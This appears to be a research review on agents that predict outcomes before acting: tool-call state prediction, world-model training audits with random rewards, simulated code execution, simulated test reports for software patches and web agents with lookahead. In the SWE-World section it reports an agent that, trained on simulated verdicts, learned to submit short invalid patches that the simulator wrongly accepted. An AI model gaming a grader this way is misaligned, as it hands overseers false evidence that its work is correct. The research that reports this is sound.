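Guo and colleagues describe a problem with the model's rejections, but their account is hard to follow. They report a "true negative ratio" below 50%. That term normally means the share of wrong calls that a check rejects, so the model would be too lenient. Their explanation also implies leniency, since they say that reinforcement learning made most calls succeed and the model learned to predict success. Yet they also say that the model "over-refuses", rejecting many correct calls, which is the opposite problem.

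The estimates above fit the second description better. At the 92% threshold, the model rejects about 66% to 73% of wrong calls, but only 34% to 48% of its refusals are justified, and this may be what the ratio measures. If so, the ratio can arise without bias in the model. When five calls out of six are right, even a decent check will reject many right ones. With the same t and f on a set of calls that were half wrong, about 80% of the refusals would be justified. The distinction matters because Guo and colleagues suggest training on more failed calls, which should help a model that expects too many passes but could make a model that refuses too often worse.

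### Beyond single calls

On longer tasks, a call can pass every check and still be a mistake, such as booking a flight for the wrong day. *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted DyMo to three benchmarks whose tasks take about three to fourteen tool calls each, and compared it with an ordinary agent that reasons and acts without predicting anything. With two small open models tested on each benchmark, DyMo completed more tasks than the ordinary agent in only one of the six comparisons. Its average success rate was 26.4%, against 28.3% for the ordinary agent.

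This is weak evidence against DyMo, since the comparison comes from researchers with a competing method, and GPT-4o decided which tasks had succeeded. Their own method skips the predicted state. It trains a scorer to estimate

V(s, a) = the chance that the whole task succeeds, given the history s and the candidate call a

and the agent makes the call with the highest estimate, weighted by the scorer's confidence. This agent completed 49.7% of tasks on average, and 43.7% without the guided choice of calls. Simulation comes in earlier, as a source of training data. A language model imagines the next several calls after each of two options and judges whether each path would complete the task. Average success fell to 43.9% when they left those comparisons out. Predicting whether the task will succeed may therefore be a better target than predicting whether the next call will pass, at least for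 choosing between calls.

### Does learning to predict make an agent act better?

DyMo also improved the model before any selection took place. Guo and colleagues trained four versions, with and without the state-prediction examples and with and without the prediction loss, and tested all four with greedy decoding:

| Fine-tuning data | Reinforcement learning without the prediction loss | With the prediction loss |
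|---|---|---|
| Function calls only | 80.2% | 83.2% |
| Function calls and state predictions | 82.0% | 86.7% |

The two ingredients together add 6.5 points, much more than choosing among 64 candidates does. A model that has learned which calls fail might well make fewer failing calls. After fine-tuning alone, the version with state predictions correctly made no call 76% of the time when no tool fitted, compared with 58% for the version without them.

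Many researchers expect that learning to predict an environment's responses will help agents understand the outcomes of their actions and make better decisions, as *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) states. *ECHO* (2026) trains terminal agents this way by adding a loss for predicting the terminal's raw output. But an improvement after such training doesn't show that the predictions caused it, because the model has also had more training, more practice at reasoning about the environment and more exposure to its vocabulary.

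RWML, from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), is the method that researchers have examined most closely on this point. Given a history and an action, the model reasons about what will happen and writes a prediction of the next observation. A second model converts the predicted and real observations into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the prediction earns a reward of 1 if the two are similar enough. Training then reinforces predictions that score above the average of several attempts at the same example, with no reward for completing tasks.

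RWML raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on ALFWorld's household tasks from 13.0% to 32.6%. The model's predictions improved more. Human raters who did not know which model had written each prediction judged 11% adequate before training and 67% afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning on the exact wording of the next observation instead cut task success to 2.8%.

### Training on the wrong answers

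Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested the explanation directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in the manner of RWML on 20,000 recorded steps from ALFWorld, in three versions that differed only in the reward:

- **True observations.** A prediction earns the reward if it resembles what really happened next.
- **Mismatched observations.** The target is a real observation from a different training example. After the agent opens a microwave, for instance, the "right" answer might describe the contents of a drawer.
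- **Coin flips.** Each prediction earns 1 or 0 at random, whatever it says.

They then used another language model to judge how well each model predicted 1,200 new steps, and measured how often each model completed tasks as an agent. They ran the tasks twice, once with a list of the permitted actions in the prompt and once without.

| Training | Predictions right | pass@1, with list | pass@64, with list | pass@1, no list | pass@64, no list |
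|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% | 52.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% | 70.8% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 74.1% |

Training on mismatched observations made the model much worse at predicting than it was before training, but it kept 89% of the improvement in pass@1 when the prompt listed the actions. Training on coin flips kept 73%. On pass@64, true observations gave no clear advantage over mismatched ones, and coin flips did best. When the model had to write its actions without a list, the model trained on true observations did worst of the three.

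The same pattern appeared in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. Training on true observations raised prediction accuracy from 36.7% to 71.7%, and training on mismatched ones lowered it to 10.1%. The two models had almost the same pass@1 (1.7% and 1.1%), though rates this low leave little room for a difference. Che and colleagues also tried another training method on ALFWorld, in which the model imitates a copy of itself that can see the target observation. True targets again gave better predictions (59.1% against 43.8%) but only slightly better pass@1 (29.3% against 26.7%).

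Some of the improvement came from basic competence rather than knowledge of the environment. Even with the list in its prompt, the untrained model failed to carry out any action on 63% of its steps and repeated itself on a quarter of them. All three kinds of training reduced the failures to between 14% and 20% and the repetition to about 3% or less. The trained models also revised their reasoning more often and compared more candidate actions.

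### How far to trust the coin flips

Researchers disagree about why training on random rewards sometimes improves a model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute, which began with mathematics. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse. One explanation is that a limit on how much each training step can change the model happens to reinforce behaviors it already had. Another is that the Qwen model's training data included the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct over half of MATH-500, while a Llama model could reconstruct under 4%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports further experiments in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

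Che and colleagues used only Qwen2.5 models, so their coin-flip result may not hold for other model families. Their comparison with mismatched observations is also a better test of whether an agent needs good predictions. The coin-flip model still predicted 52.8% of steps correctly, nearly as many as the model trained on true outcomes, so its success as an agent is little evidence either way.

Another experiment by Che and colleagues suggests caution about small differences. They scored predictions against the true observations as before, but then shuffled the scores among the eight predictions for each example. Like coin flips, this breaks the link between a prediction and its reward, but pass@64 with the list was 71.5%, compared with 87.2% for coin flips. That gap is far larger than the one between true and mismatched observations. One possible reason is that eight equal scores give the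 model nothing to learn from, even after shuffling, whereas coin flips almost always give a group some ones and some zeros. Chance may also play a part, since the researchers appear to have trained each version once.

A control experiment in the RWML paper supports the opposite conclusion. It used the same data and amount of training but rewarded any prediction in the correct format. Success on ALFWorld rose only from 13.0% to 15.1%, compared with 32.6% for the full method, and the paper concludes that the gain comes from learning about the environment. The two results are less contradictory than they seem. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that a format reward depends on the response, unlike an independent random reward. Once the model always gets the format right, all its attempts earn the same reward and training practically stops, so the control can't show what further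 changes to the model would have done. Training on mismatched observations avoids this problem because the model still has a target.

### What the audit leaves open

The audit undermines the common inference that when an agent acts better after learning to predict observations, the predictions are the reason. To conclude this, one must also train an agent on wrong observations for comparison. Guo and colleagues never trained a version of DyMo on shuffled pass and error messages, so some of the 6.5 points could come from the extra training itself.

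With the list of actions, correct observations still led to a pass@1 2.75 points higher than mismatched ones did, and a stronger agent might benefit more. An agent that already writes valid actions and avoids loops has less to gain from generic practice, so knowledge of the environment could account for a larger share of any improvement.

Prediction training might also help by preparing a model for later reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, models that had prediction training followed by ordinary reinforcement learning on ALFWorld tasks reached 87.9% success, compared with 81.0% for models that skipped the prediction training. Che and colleagues did not test whether mismatched observations would have prepared the model equally well. They cite Prakhar Gupta and colleagues (2025), who trained models on Rubik's cubes and found that those with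 a more accurate internal representation of the cube gained more from later reinforcement learning.

The next observation may be a poor training target. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) argues that it contains whatever the environment happens to reveal, most of which may not affect what the agent should do. Its alternative method builds each target from what the agent needs to know for its next decision. This method outperformed next-observation training in two environments and with models of two sizes.

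Che and colleagues never used a prediction to accept or reject an action. That use depends directly on accuracy, and a model that gets 27% of its predictions right would be a bad filter. In one of their examples, an agent trained on mismatched observations had to heat an apple, and was holding it in front of an open microwave. It reasoned that the microwave wouldn't work because there was no apple inside, and considered the stove. Then it tried the microwave anyway, and the apple got hot. If it had used its prediction to filter actions, it would have rejected the right one.

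The audit's figures suggest how much a good filter could help. With the list of actions, the coin-flip model completed 30.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 87.2% at least once in 64 attempts. It can usually produce a successful attempt within 64 tries, but random rewards gave it no way to recognise one.

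## Simulated program execution compared with real execution

A model can try to tell whether a program it has written works by tracing it on a test input and comparing the predicted output with the correct one. Code is especially well suited to measuring such a check, because researchers can have a model predict what a program will print and then run it on the same input. If they choose among the same candidate programs once by simulation and once by execution, any difference in the results comes from errors in the simulation. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, call this difference the simulation gap.

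### One bug, two traces

Suppose a model has to write a function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The problem statement includes one test: for n = 4, the answer is 10. The model writes:

```
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        s = s + i
    return s
```

In Python, range(1, n) stops at n − 1, so the loop leaves out the last number. Here are two traces of the program for n = 4:

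| Step | Faithful trace | Mistaken trace |
|---|---|---|
| i = 1 | s = 1 | s = 1 |
| i = 2 | s = 3 | s = 3 |
| i = 3 | s = 6 | s = 6 |
| i = 4 | the loop has already ended | s = 10 |
| Predicted output | 6 | 10 |
| Verdict | reject | accept |

All the sums in the mistaken trace are correct. Its only error is treating the range as if it included its end point, and the same error caused the bug in the program. Running the program would return 6 regardless of how the trace treats the range.

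Random errors in the simulation do less harm. If the model added 3 and 3 and got 7, it would still reject the program, because the expected output is 10. It would accept the program only if its error happened to produce 10. So when the expected output is known, random errors mostly cause false rejections, while false acceptances tend to come from mistaken beliefs that affected both the program and the trace. Random errors are more likely to cause false acceptances when a program prints only "yes" or "no", because they can easily produce the expected answer.

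### Teaching a model to trace programs

Meta's Code World Model (CWM) is an open model with 32 billion parameters, trained on the text of programs and on records of them running. *CWM* (2025) reports that the training data came from the Python interpreter and from agents working in software environments. The model can step through a program, writing each line that runs and the variables' values after it.

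Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, studied where these traces go wrong. CWM predicted the right result for 85.0% of the short functions in the CruxEval-O test and 91.4% of cases from HumanEval. Text strings made up only 46% of the outputs on CruxEval-O but accounted for 73% of the wrong predictions. When Rahmani nested five simple operations on non-string data such as numbers and lists, CWM was right in all 70 cases. With string operations, its accuracy was 75% for two nested operations and 25% for five. CWM got individual string operations right about 95% of the time, so its accuracy for five would have been 79% if errors were independent.

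According to Rahmani, CWM can miss a separator because language models read text in chunks, and the same characters can fall into different chunks depending on their neighbours. On long sequences of commands that only swapped values between variables, CWM's usual error was to write a next command that wasn't in the program. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, CWM still had the right values 90% of the time after 128 steps.

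Tracing every line also produces a lot of text. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), CWM cannot jump directly to a later line. The paper's alternative is a model that learns to respond to debugger commands, such as running to a chosen breakpoint.

Maimon and colleagues trained CWM and two smaller Qwen2.5 models to trace programs in ordinary language. They recorded the execution of about 30 million Python functions and 35,000 programs that language models had written for programming contests. Another model then turned the recordings into explanations, which can summarise steps instead of listing each one, as with a loop that reverses a string, and can include the purpose of a calculation.

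The researchers discarded explanations that ended in the wrong output, which left about 80 million for the ordinary functions and 115,000 for the contest programs. This filter does not catch every false step. One published example describes a stored value as increasing by 1 each time. The value actually stays at 1 throughout, but the final answer is correct. Adding the explanations to the training data still raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on CruxEval-O from 48.5% to 75.5%.

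The next stage was reinforcement learning on about 143,000 examples. The model was given a program and an input, and received a reward of +1 for predicting the exact output and −1 for anything else. All the programs in this stage were correct solutions to their contest problems. That may be a weakness, because a model could get these rewards by predicting what a program is meant to print, and would then miss bugs.

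To test the models, Maimon and colleagues had them write solutions to problems from two collections, CodeContests and LiveCodeBench, and kept the faulty programs in. These are the shares of outputs that the models predicted correctly on the first try:

| Simulator | Programs for CodeContests | Programs for LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| CWM as Meta released it | 57.7% | 68.6% |
| CWM, trained to solve and to predict outputs | 80.2% | 86.5% |
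| CWM, trained only to predict outputs | 85.0% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to solve and to predict outputs | 68.4% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained only to predict outputs | 74.6% | 80.1% |

The models trained both to write and to simulate programs predicted the outputs of programs they had written themselves. They did worse than the models trained only to simulate programs, so learning to write programs seems to use some of the capacity needed to simulate them.

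These figures put a rough upper limit on false acceptances. If CWM's 80.2% accuracy holds equally for programs that pass a test and programs that fail it, CWM accepts 80.2% of those that pass. It mispredicts the output of 19.8% of those that fail, and accepts only those whose predicted output matches the expected output. The ratio t/f is therefore at least 4 for a single test, and probably higher. But Maimon and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for faulty programs, where shared beliefs would cause the most errors.

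### Choosing the program that should pass

Each contest problem comes with one to four public tests, which are available to the model, and a larger set of private tests that determine whether a solution is correct. To choose among k candidate programs, the model simulates each one on every public test. Ordinary code then compares the predicted outputs with the expected ones and selects the candidate with the most predicted passes, breaking ties at random.

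A version of CWM trained only to solve contest problems had plenty of room for improvement, even though its prompt included the public tests. It passed all the public tests for 73.4% of CodeContests problems on a single attempt, and at least one of ten attempts passed them all for 87.6%.

Maimon and colleagues report that choosing by simulation raised the share of correct solutions by up to 5.5 percentage points, although another passage in the paper gives a range of 2 to 8 points. Choosing by real execution did better. The gap between the two methods was fairly small for CWM and larger for Qwen2.5-7B, but Qwen's gap shrank when a copy of the model trained only to predict outputs did the checking. CWM also predicted the outputs of programs by Qwen3-32B with 86.1% accuracy, and choosing among those programs by simulation worked almost as well as choosing by running them.

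### Repairing a program from its predicted output

The model can also rewrite its program when it predicts a failure. In the first stage of each round, it sees only the program and a test input, and predicts the output. In the second stage, it sees the problem, the program, the expected output and its own prediction in a fresh prompt, and either submits the program or writes a new one. Keeping the expected output out of the first stage stops the model from adjusting its prediction to match.

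In one example, a program had to check whether typing one string, with backspace pressed in place of some of its letters, could produce another. Pressing backspace on an empty line does nothing, but the program treated it as impossible. The model traced the program and predicted "NO" for every test case, though two answers should have been "YES". It then removed the faulty condition, traced the new version and submitted it.

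Maimon and colleagues trained CWM for this process with real outputs as feedback, then tested it with either simulated or real outputs. It could revise its program up to nine times. The table gives success rates on a single run:

| Method | CodeContests, private tests | CodeContests, public tests | LiveCodeBench, private tests | LiveCodeBench, public tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWM as released, one attempt | 49.0% | 60.8% | 57.4% | 71.4% |
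| CWM trained to solve, one attempt | 60.8% | 74.7% | 61.0% | 82.9% |
| Repair from simulated outputs | 63.2% | 82.5% | 62.3% | 87.1% |
| Repair from real outputs | 65.3% | 86.1% | 63.8% | 88.5% |

On private tests, repair using real outputs scored 4.5 points higher on CodeContests and 2.8 points higher on LiveCodeBench than the version trained only to solve problems. Repair using simulated outputs achieved about half of each gain. Even with real execution, about a fifth of the final CodeContests programs passed the public tests but failed the private ones, so the small number of public tests limited the results more than the simulation did.

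On CodeContests, the repair model's first programs were correct 57.8% of the time, three points below the model trained only to solve problems. Repair then fixed about a quarter of the wrong programs and broke about 9% of the right ones. More than half of the resulting 5.4-point improvement made up for the weaker start. Most of the programs that repair broke must still have passed the public tests, because repair turned a pass on those tests into a failure in only 1.2% of cases.

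Choosing the best of ten independent programs worked better than repairing one program up to nine times. Maimon and colleagues suspect that the model keeps patching its original idea instead of trying a different one. The model also usually stopped early, after 3.3 programs on average.

The same procedure lowered success rates in models without the training. The rate fell by 10.6 points on CodeContests and 20.1 points on LiveCodeBench for Qwen3-32B, and by 4.8 and 7.4 points for the released version of CWM. These models often mispredicted the outputs and ignored the feedback.

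### Someone else defined success

In all these experiments, the problem statement supplied the expected outputs, so the model had to simulate the program but not decide what a correct result would look like. An airline agent has a harder task because it isn't given the correct final state of the database.

A model could write its own tests when the problem has none. It would also have to work out the expected outputs, and if it had misread the problem, the program and the tests could contain the same mistake. The gains that Maimon and colleagues measured might not carry over to that case.

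The results come from single-file programs. The model has trouble with demanding arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers. Private tests can also impose time limits, and predicting a program's output on a small example does not show whether it is fast enough for a large one.

### Simulated test reports for software patches

Real software projects are harder to simulate than contest programs, but a substitute for running them would also be more valuable. Each project needs its own combination of supporting software, which developers often package with a tool called Docker. Building and storing thousands of these packages is expensive, and some projects fail to build.

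*SWE-World* (Sun, Song et al., 2026) replaces only part of this environment. The agent reads and edits real files, because this takes little computation and an invented file could badly mislead it. When the agent runs the project's code, a language model predicts what the terminal would print. Once the agent submits a patch, a second model writes a simulated test report and a pass-or-fail verdict.

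The larger of the two test simulators agreed with the real tests on 77% of patches, and 78% of the patches it accepted were correct. These and its other scores imply that it accepted about 81% of correct patches and 27% of wrong ones, so acceptance roughly tripled the odds that a patch was correct.

Sun and colleagues used the smaller simulator, which was nearly as accurate, to choose among eight patches for each problem in SWE-Bench Verified. It simulated the tests three times per patch, and they chose the patch with the highest average verdict. The share of problems solved rose from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two other checkers, which score the agent's work without simulating tests, reached 59.4% and 59.6% with eight patches.

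The 68.2% result has a serious limitation because the simulator's input includes the reference patch (the known correct solution), the tests that decide success, and an analysis of the bug written using both. A developer facing an unsolved bug has no reference patch. The experiment therefore measures how well a model can predict test results when it already has a correct solution for comparison. Access to that solution may explain part of the simulator's lead over the other checkers.

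Simulated terminal output was a poorer substitute for real output, even though the simulator was also given the reference patch. An agent using MiniMax-M2.1 solved 68.4% of the problems with real output, 60.2% with the best simulator, and 55.2% with a smaller one.

Sun and colleagues also trained agents on the simulated verdicts. When the test simulator gave its verdict without reasoning first, the agent learned to submit short, invalid patches that the simulator wrongly accepted. Training was stable when the simulator reasoned first. In a separate comparison, reasoning raised the accuracy of the verdicts from 57.8% to 71.2%.

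In this system, whether a command actually runs depends on its type, not on the agent's confidence. The real tests run only after the agent has made its final choice, to score the result, so the agent can't use them to correct errors from a bad simulation.

### Predicting which experiment will win

Running a candidate program that trains a machine-learning model can take up to nine hours. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, asked whether a language model could tell which of two such programs would get the better result. They collected 895 programs for 26 tasks, such as classifying plant diseases from photographs and predicting taxi fares, and formed 18,438 pairs.

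DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Always choosing the more complex program would have scored 50.8%. When an agent runs the programs, it normally trains its model on part of the data and measures the result on another part. Choosing by that measurement identified the program that did better on the final test only 72.2% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore got about half the improvement over guessing that hours of running the programs would have provided.

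The prediction is closer to an expert's guess about which method suits the data than to a trace of the program, since no language model can follow billions of training calculations line by line. In a smaller version of the test, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 56.7% when given only the task and the code. Adding a written report on the data raised the score to 61.3%, while adding an irrelevant report made almost no difference. Zheng and colleagues produced the data reports by running a short analysis script on the real data, so the prediction relied partly on real observation.

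The predictions were much less useful for ranking longer lists of programs. With five programs, the model put the best one first 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Zheng and colleagues built an agent called FOREAGENT around these predictions. At each improvement step, it writes ten candidate programs, compares them in pairs with a confidence threshold of 0.7, and runs only the winner. The measured result guides the next round. A wrong prediction can waste a run or discard a better candidate, but the agent never uses a prediction as its final evidence.

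On five scientific tasks with a 12-hour limit, FOREAGENT reached its best performance in about a sixth of the time an otherwise similar agent needed. The share of human contestants it beat was 6% higher on average. Its attempts to improve a program raised the final test score 53% of the time, compared with 30% for the other agent. Running the top two candidates instead of one lowered the overall score, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the extra noisy measurements. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only five tasks and three runs of each.

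### Writing the simulator as a program

In all these systems, a language model makes every prediction itself. Li and colleagues contrast this with an approach in which the language model writes a program that does the simulating. Researchers also call these programs code world models, although they have little in common with Meta's CWM.

In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Merler and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a written description of an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot. The model wrote a Python function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, the reward and whether the episode has ended. The researchers then tested the function on recorded transitions, usually from ten episodes of at most 100 steps each. When a prediction was wrong, the model could use that case to revise the code.

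Writing the simulator as code makes errors much easier to find before an agent relies on it. A failed test shows a specific case that the code gets wrong, and a corrected rule applies every time that case comes up. Running the program is also ten thousand to a million times faster than asking a language model for each prediction, so a planner can try far more sequences of actions.

In one experiment, a planner used these programs to play a simplified game in which the player must match weapons to monsters. A score of 0 means the planner did no better than random play, and 1 means it did as well as a planner with access to the real game.

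| Author of the simulator | Calls to the language model | Accuracy on recorded transitions | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 50 | 58% | −0.11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10 | 71% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 100% | 1.00 |

The planner matched the oracle only when the simulator was perfect. In 18 other environments, planners also did worse than the accuracy of their simulator programs would suggest, often because the programs failed to predict how an episode ends. Accuracy here is an average over predictions of the next state, the reward and the end signal. If an episode has 100 steps and the only reward comes at the end, a program that gets everything right except that reward and the ending still scores 99.3%, but its simulations would give a planner no sign that the goal exists.

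Some environments were also much harder to write as programs. GPT-4 Turbo's programs averaged 91% accuracy where the agent chose from a fixed list of actions, but only 40% where it controlled continuous quantities such as the forces on a robot's joints. Newer models would probably do better. Business software poses a different problem because some of its rules may be missing from the description or, as with ServiceNow, hard to express in the chosen notation.

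Dainese and colleagues assume that the environment is deterministic and fully visible to the agent. Otherwise, the same visible state and action can lead to different results, so a failed test would not prove that the program is wrong.

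## Simulated lookahead in agents that act over many steps

An agent that shops on a website or tidies a kitchen chooses an action, sees what happens and chooses again until the task is done. A simulated check can help at many of these steps, but it can also do harm at each of them by rejecting a good action or favouring a bad one. Researchers usually score agents on the whole task, and they usually compare agents that use simulated checks with a plain agent, which reasons briefly and then carries out the first action it comes up with.

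### Web agents that look one step ahead

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built an early agent of this kind, WebDreamer, on GPT-4o. At each step it does the following:

1. The model samples several candidate actions, such as clicking "Electronics" or typing "Disk" into the search box, and discards those that look irrelevant.
2. For each remaining candidate, it describes in a sentence or two what would change on the page.
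3. It rates each imagined outcome as 1 (task complete), 0.5 (on track) or 0 (wrong), and averages several ratings.
4. The agent carries out the candidate with the highest average, looks at the real page and starts again.

An agent can also try the candidate actions for real on a copy of a website that researchers can reset. In tree search, the agent follows one path, then resets the site and repeats its earlier actions to return to the point where it will try another. It sees real pages, but a language model still judges how promising they are.

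Gu and colleagues compared the methods on VisualWebArena, which uses copies of a shop, a forum and a site for classified ads, and on two sets of tasks on live websites, where tree search is not feasible. They also replaced GPT-4o as the simulator with smaller models:

| Agent | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
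| WebDreamer, GPT-4o as simulator | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-7B as simulator | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B as simulator | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| Tree search on the real pages | 26.2% | not possible | not possible |

On VisualWebArena, WebDreamer achieved about 70% of tree search's improvement. It took three to four minutes per task, compared with 12 to 16 for tree search and just over one for the plain agent.

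Dreamer-7B is Qwen2-VL-7B trained on 3.1 million recorded web actions and their results. On two of the three benchmarks, the agent did slightly worse with the untrained Qwen2-VL-7B as its simulator than with no simulation.

*Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) first tested whether the models of the time could predict the web page an action would lead to. Each model was given a page and an action, and had to choose between the real next page and a similar page from the same session. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged about 55%, where guessing would score 50%. In a second test, GPT-4o picked the right action from ten candidates 53% of the time, and 73% of the time when it could see the true result of each one. The models therefore seemed to be worse at predicting results than at choosing an action once they knew the results.

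Chae and colleagues trained a separate simulator, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on 14,000 recorded steps to predict only what an action changes on the page. Their agent, WMA, uses these predictions to choose among sampled candidate actions. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of real sites, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 12.8% to 16.6%. In an earlier paper, tree search had raised GPT-4o's rate from 15.0% to 19.2%. The gains are similar (3.8 and 4.2 points), but the baseline agents differed. WMA took less than a fifth as long as tree search.

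### Sending weak actions back for rewriting

WebDreamer and WMA always carry out the highest-rated candidate, even if every candidate looks bad. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*. Their agent, WAC, also simulates each candidate one step ahead, and a judge scores it 0, 0.5 or 1 with a written reason. If no candidate reaches a set threshold, the agent gets the rejected actions back with the reasons and proposes new ones. It can also get advice from the simulator when proposing actions.

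If no action passes within the loop's limited number of rounds, WAC carries out the best-scoring one anyway. This means it can't always prevent a bad action, which would be a serious gap in an agent that makes payments.

With Qwen3-VL-Plus in every role, the success rates were:

| Agent | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (300 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 22.7% | 12.7% |
| WebDreamer | 22.7% | 14.7% |
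| WAC | 24.5% | 16.0% |

WebDreamer's method had added six points on VisualWebArena with GPT-4o but nothing with this model. WAC completed about four more tasks than WebDreamer on each benchmark. On the live sites, an automatic judge scores the tasks, and its verdicts match people's only 85% of the time, so a difference of four tasks in 300 is weak evidence that WAC is better.

Simulation does not always help newer models less. With GLM-4.5v, the plain agent completed 12 of the 56 classified-ads tasks, WebDreamer completed 19 and WAC completed 21. With Qwen3-VL-Plus, they completed 17, 18 and 20. Shen and colleagues also added WAC's two features to WebDreamer one at a time. Rewriting raised the total from 18 tasks to 19, and advice from the simulator raised it to 20. They describe this as consistent improvement, but each feature added only one completed task.

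Chae and colleagues had earlier tried a simpler form of rewriting, in which the agent proposes one action, sees the simulated result and can revise the action. On WebArena's map tasks, this raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 11.6% to 13.4%, while choosing among several simulated candidates raised it to 22.3%. WAC, however, did equally well when it started from a single candidate. It is unclear whether rewriting one action is a good substitute for choosing among several.

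### Is it the simulation that helps?

An agent that simulates outcomes usually also samples more candidate actions and makes more model calls than a plain agent, and it sometimes relies on a second, separately trained model. Any of these differences could raise the success rate even without the simulation.

Gu and colleagues tested the first possibility by removing the simulation and having the model rate the candidate actions directly. On VisualWebArena's shopping tasks, this version scored slightly above the plain agent and well below full WebDreamer, so extra candidates alone don't explain most of the gain. The comparison doesn't control for how much text the model writes before it chooses, so some of the benefit could come from longer reasoning of any kind.

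Chae and colleagues ran a similar test on 200 WebArena tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| How the agent chooses among its candidates | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Rates the actions without simulating them | 36 |
| Simulates with GPT-4o-mini, given two examples | 35 |
| Simulates with a trained model that predicts the whole next page | 29 |
| Simulates with a trained model that predicts only the changes | 44 |

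Chae and colleagues found that simulation by an untrained model didn't help, and that a trained simulator with an unsuitable output format made the agent perform worse. The best version completed eight more tasks than the one without simulation. But its simulator had learned from 14,000 steps on the sites used in the test, and the agent had not. They didn't train an agent directly on those steps, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from simulation rather than knowledge of the sites.

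Training was also essential for checks that don't simulate the outcome. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that do household tasks in simulated homes. At each step, its method, VeGAS, samples 16 candidate actions. A verifier gives five verdicts on each action, reasoning before every verdict but never predicting the next state. The agent takes the action with the most favourable verdicts. The agent and verifier start from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

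| Agent | LangR (800 tasks) | EB-ALFRED (300 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 65% | 44% |
| Untrained verifier | 64% | 44% |
| Trained verifier | 71% | 49% |

OpenAI's o3, acting as judge, found at least one correct action among ten candidates 89% of the time, but the untrained verifier couldn't pick it out. To train a better verifier, Singhi and colleagues had o3 insert realistic mistakes into successful runs, such as fetching an apple when the task calls for a banana, and explain why each action was right or wrong.

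A majority vote that used the same number of model calls as VeGAS also improved with more samples, but by less, so extra sampling can't fully explain VeGAS's gains. The extra training could still explain them, since nobody trained the agent itself on o3's mistakes and explanations. The trained verifier also helps other agents. On EB-ALFRED, it raised the success rate of a model more than 20 times its size from 30% to 38%.

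On LangR, a version of the verifier without the camera image did just as well as the full one. It relied on the agent's written reasoning, which describes the scene. This suggests a limit on which errors the verifier can catch. Without the image, it can detect that a sponge is not a sports object, but it can't detect the error if the agent mistakes a sponge for a ball and writes "ball".

The gains are harder to untangle in Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*. Their agent simulates several candidates one step ahead and keeps notes on past successes, failures and wrong predictions, which it consults both when proposing actions and when predicting results. With one of three models, it completed 65.7% of ALFWorld's household tasks, compared with 20.1% for a plain agent. Their own analysis shows why no one can credit this to the simulation alone.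 Compared with the best possible action, the expected loss at each step is at most

selection gap + coverage gap + 2ε + λ log N

The coverage gap is how much better the best possible action is than the best candidate. The selection gap measures how well the agent uses the predictions to make its final choice, and ε is the largest error in a candidate's predicted cost. The last term is the penalty for spreading weight over N candidates instead of putting it all on the top one, and λ controls how widely the weight is spread. More accurate simulation reduces only ε, while the notes can reduce the first three terms.

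Two other simulating agents in the same tests did worse than the plain agent in seven of twelve comparisons of single attempts, across three models and two environments. In one comparison on ALFWorld, the simulating agent scored 24.6% and the plain agent 38.8%.

### Why one step has often beaten several

In principle, there is no limit to how much more reward an agent can earn by looking ahead. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves this with a small example. One action looks better at first but leads to a dead end, while another looks worse but leads to a state where the next step earns a reward of M, which can be arbitrarily large. An agent that picks the action that looks better at first earns nothing, and so does one that considers many sequences of actions but ranks them by how good they look at first. An agent that correctly simulates the consequences earns M.

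Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer with one, two and three steps of simulated lookahead on the live sites of Online-Mind2Web. It beat the plain agent at every depth, but its advantage was largest with one step.

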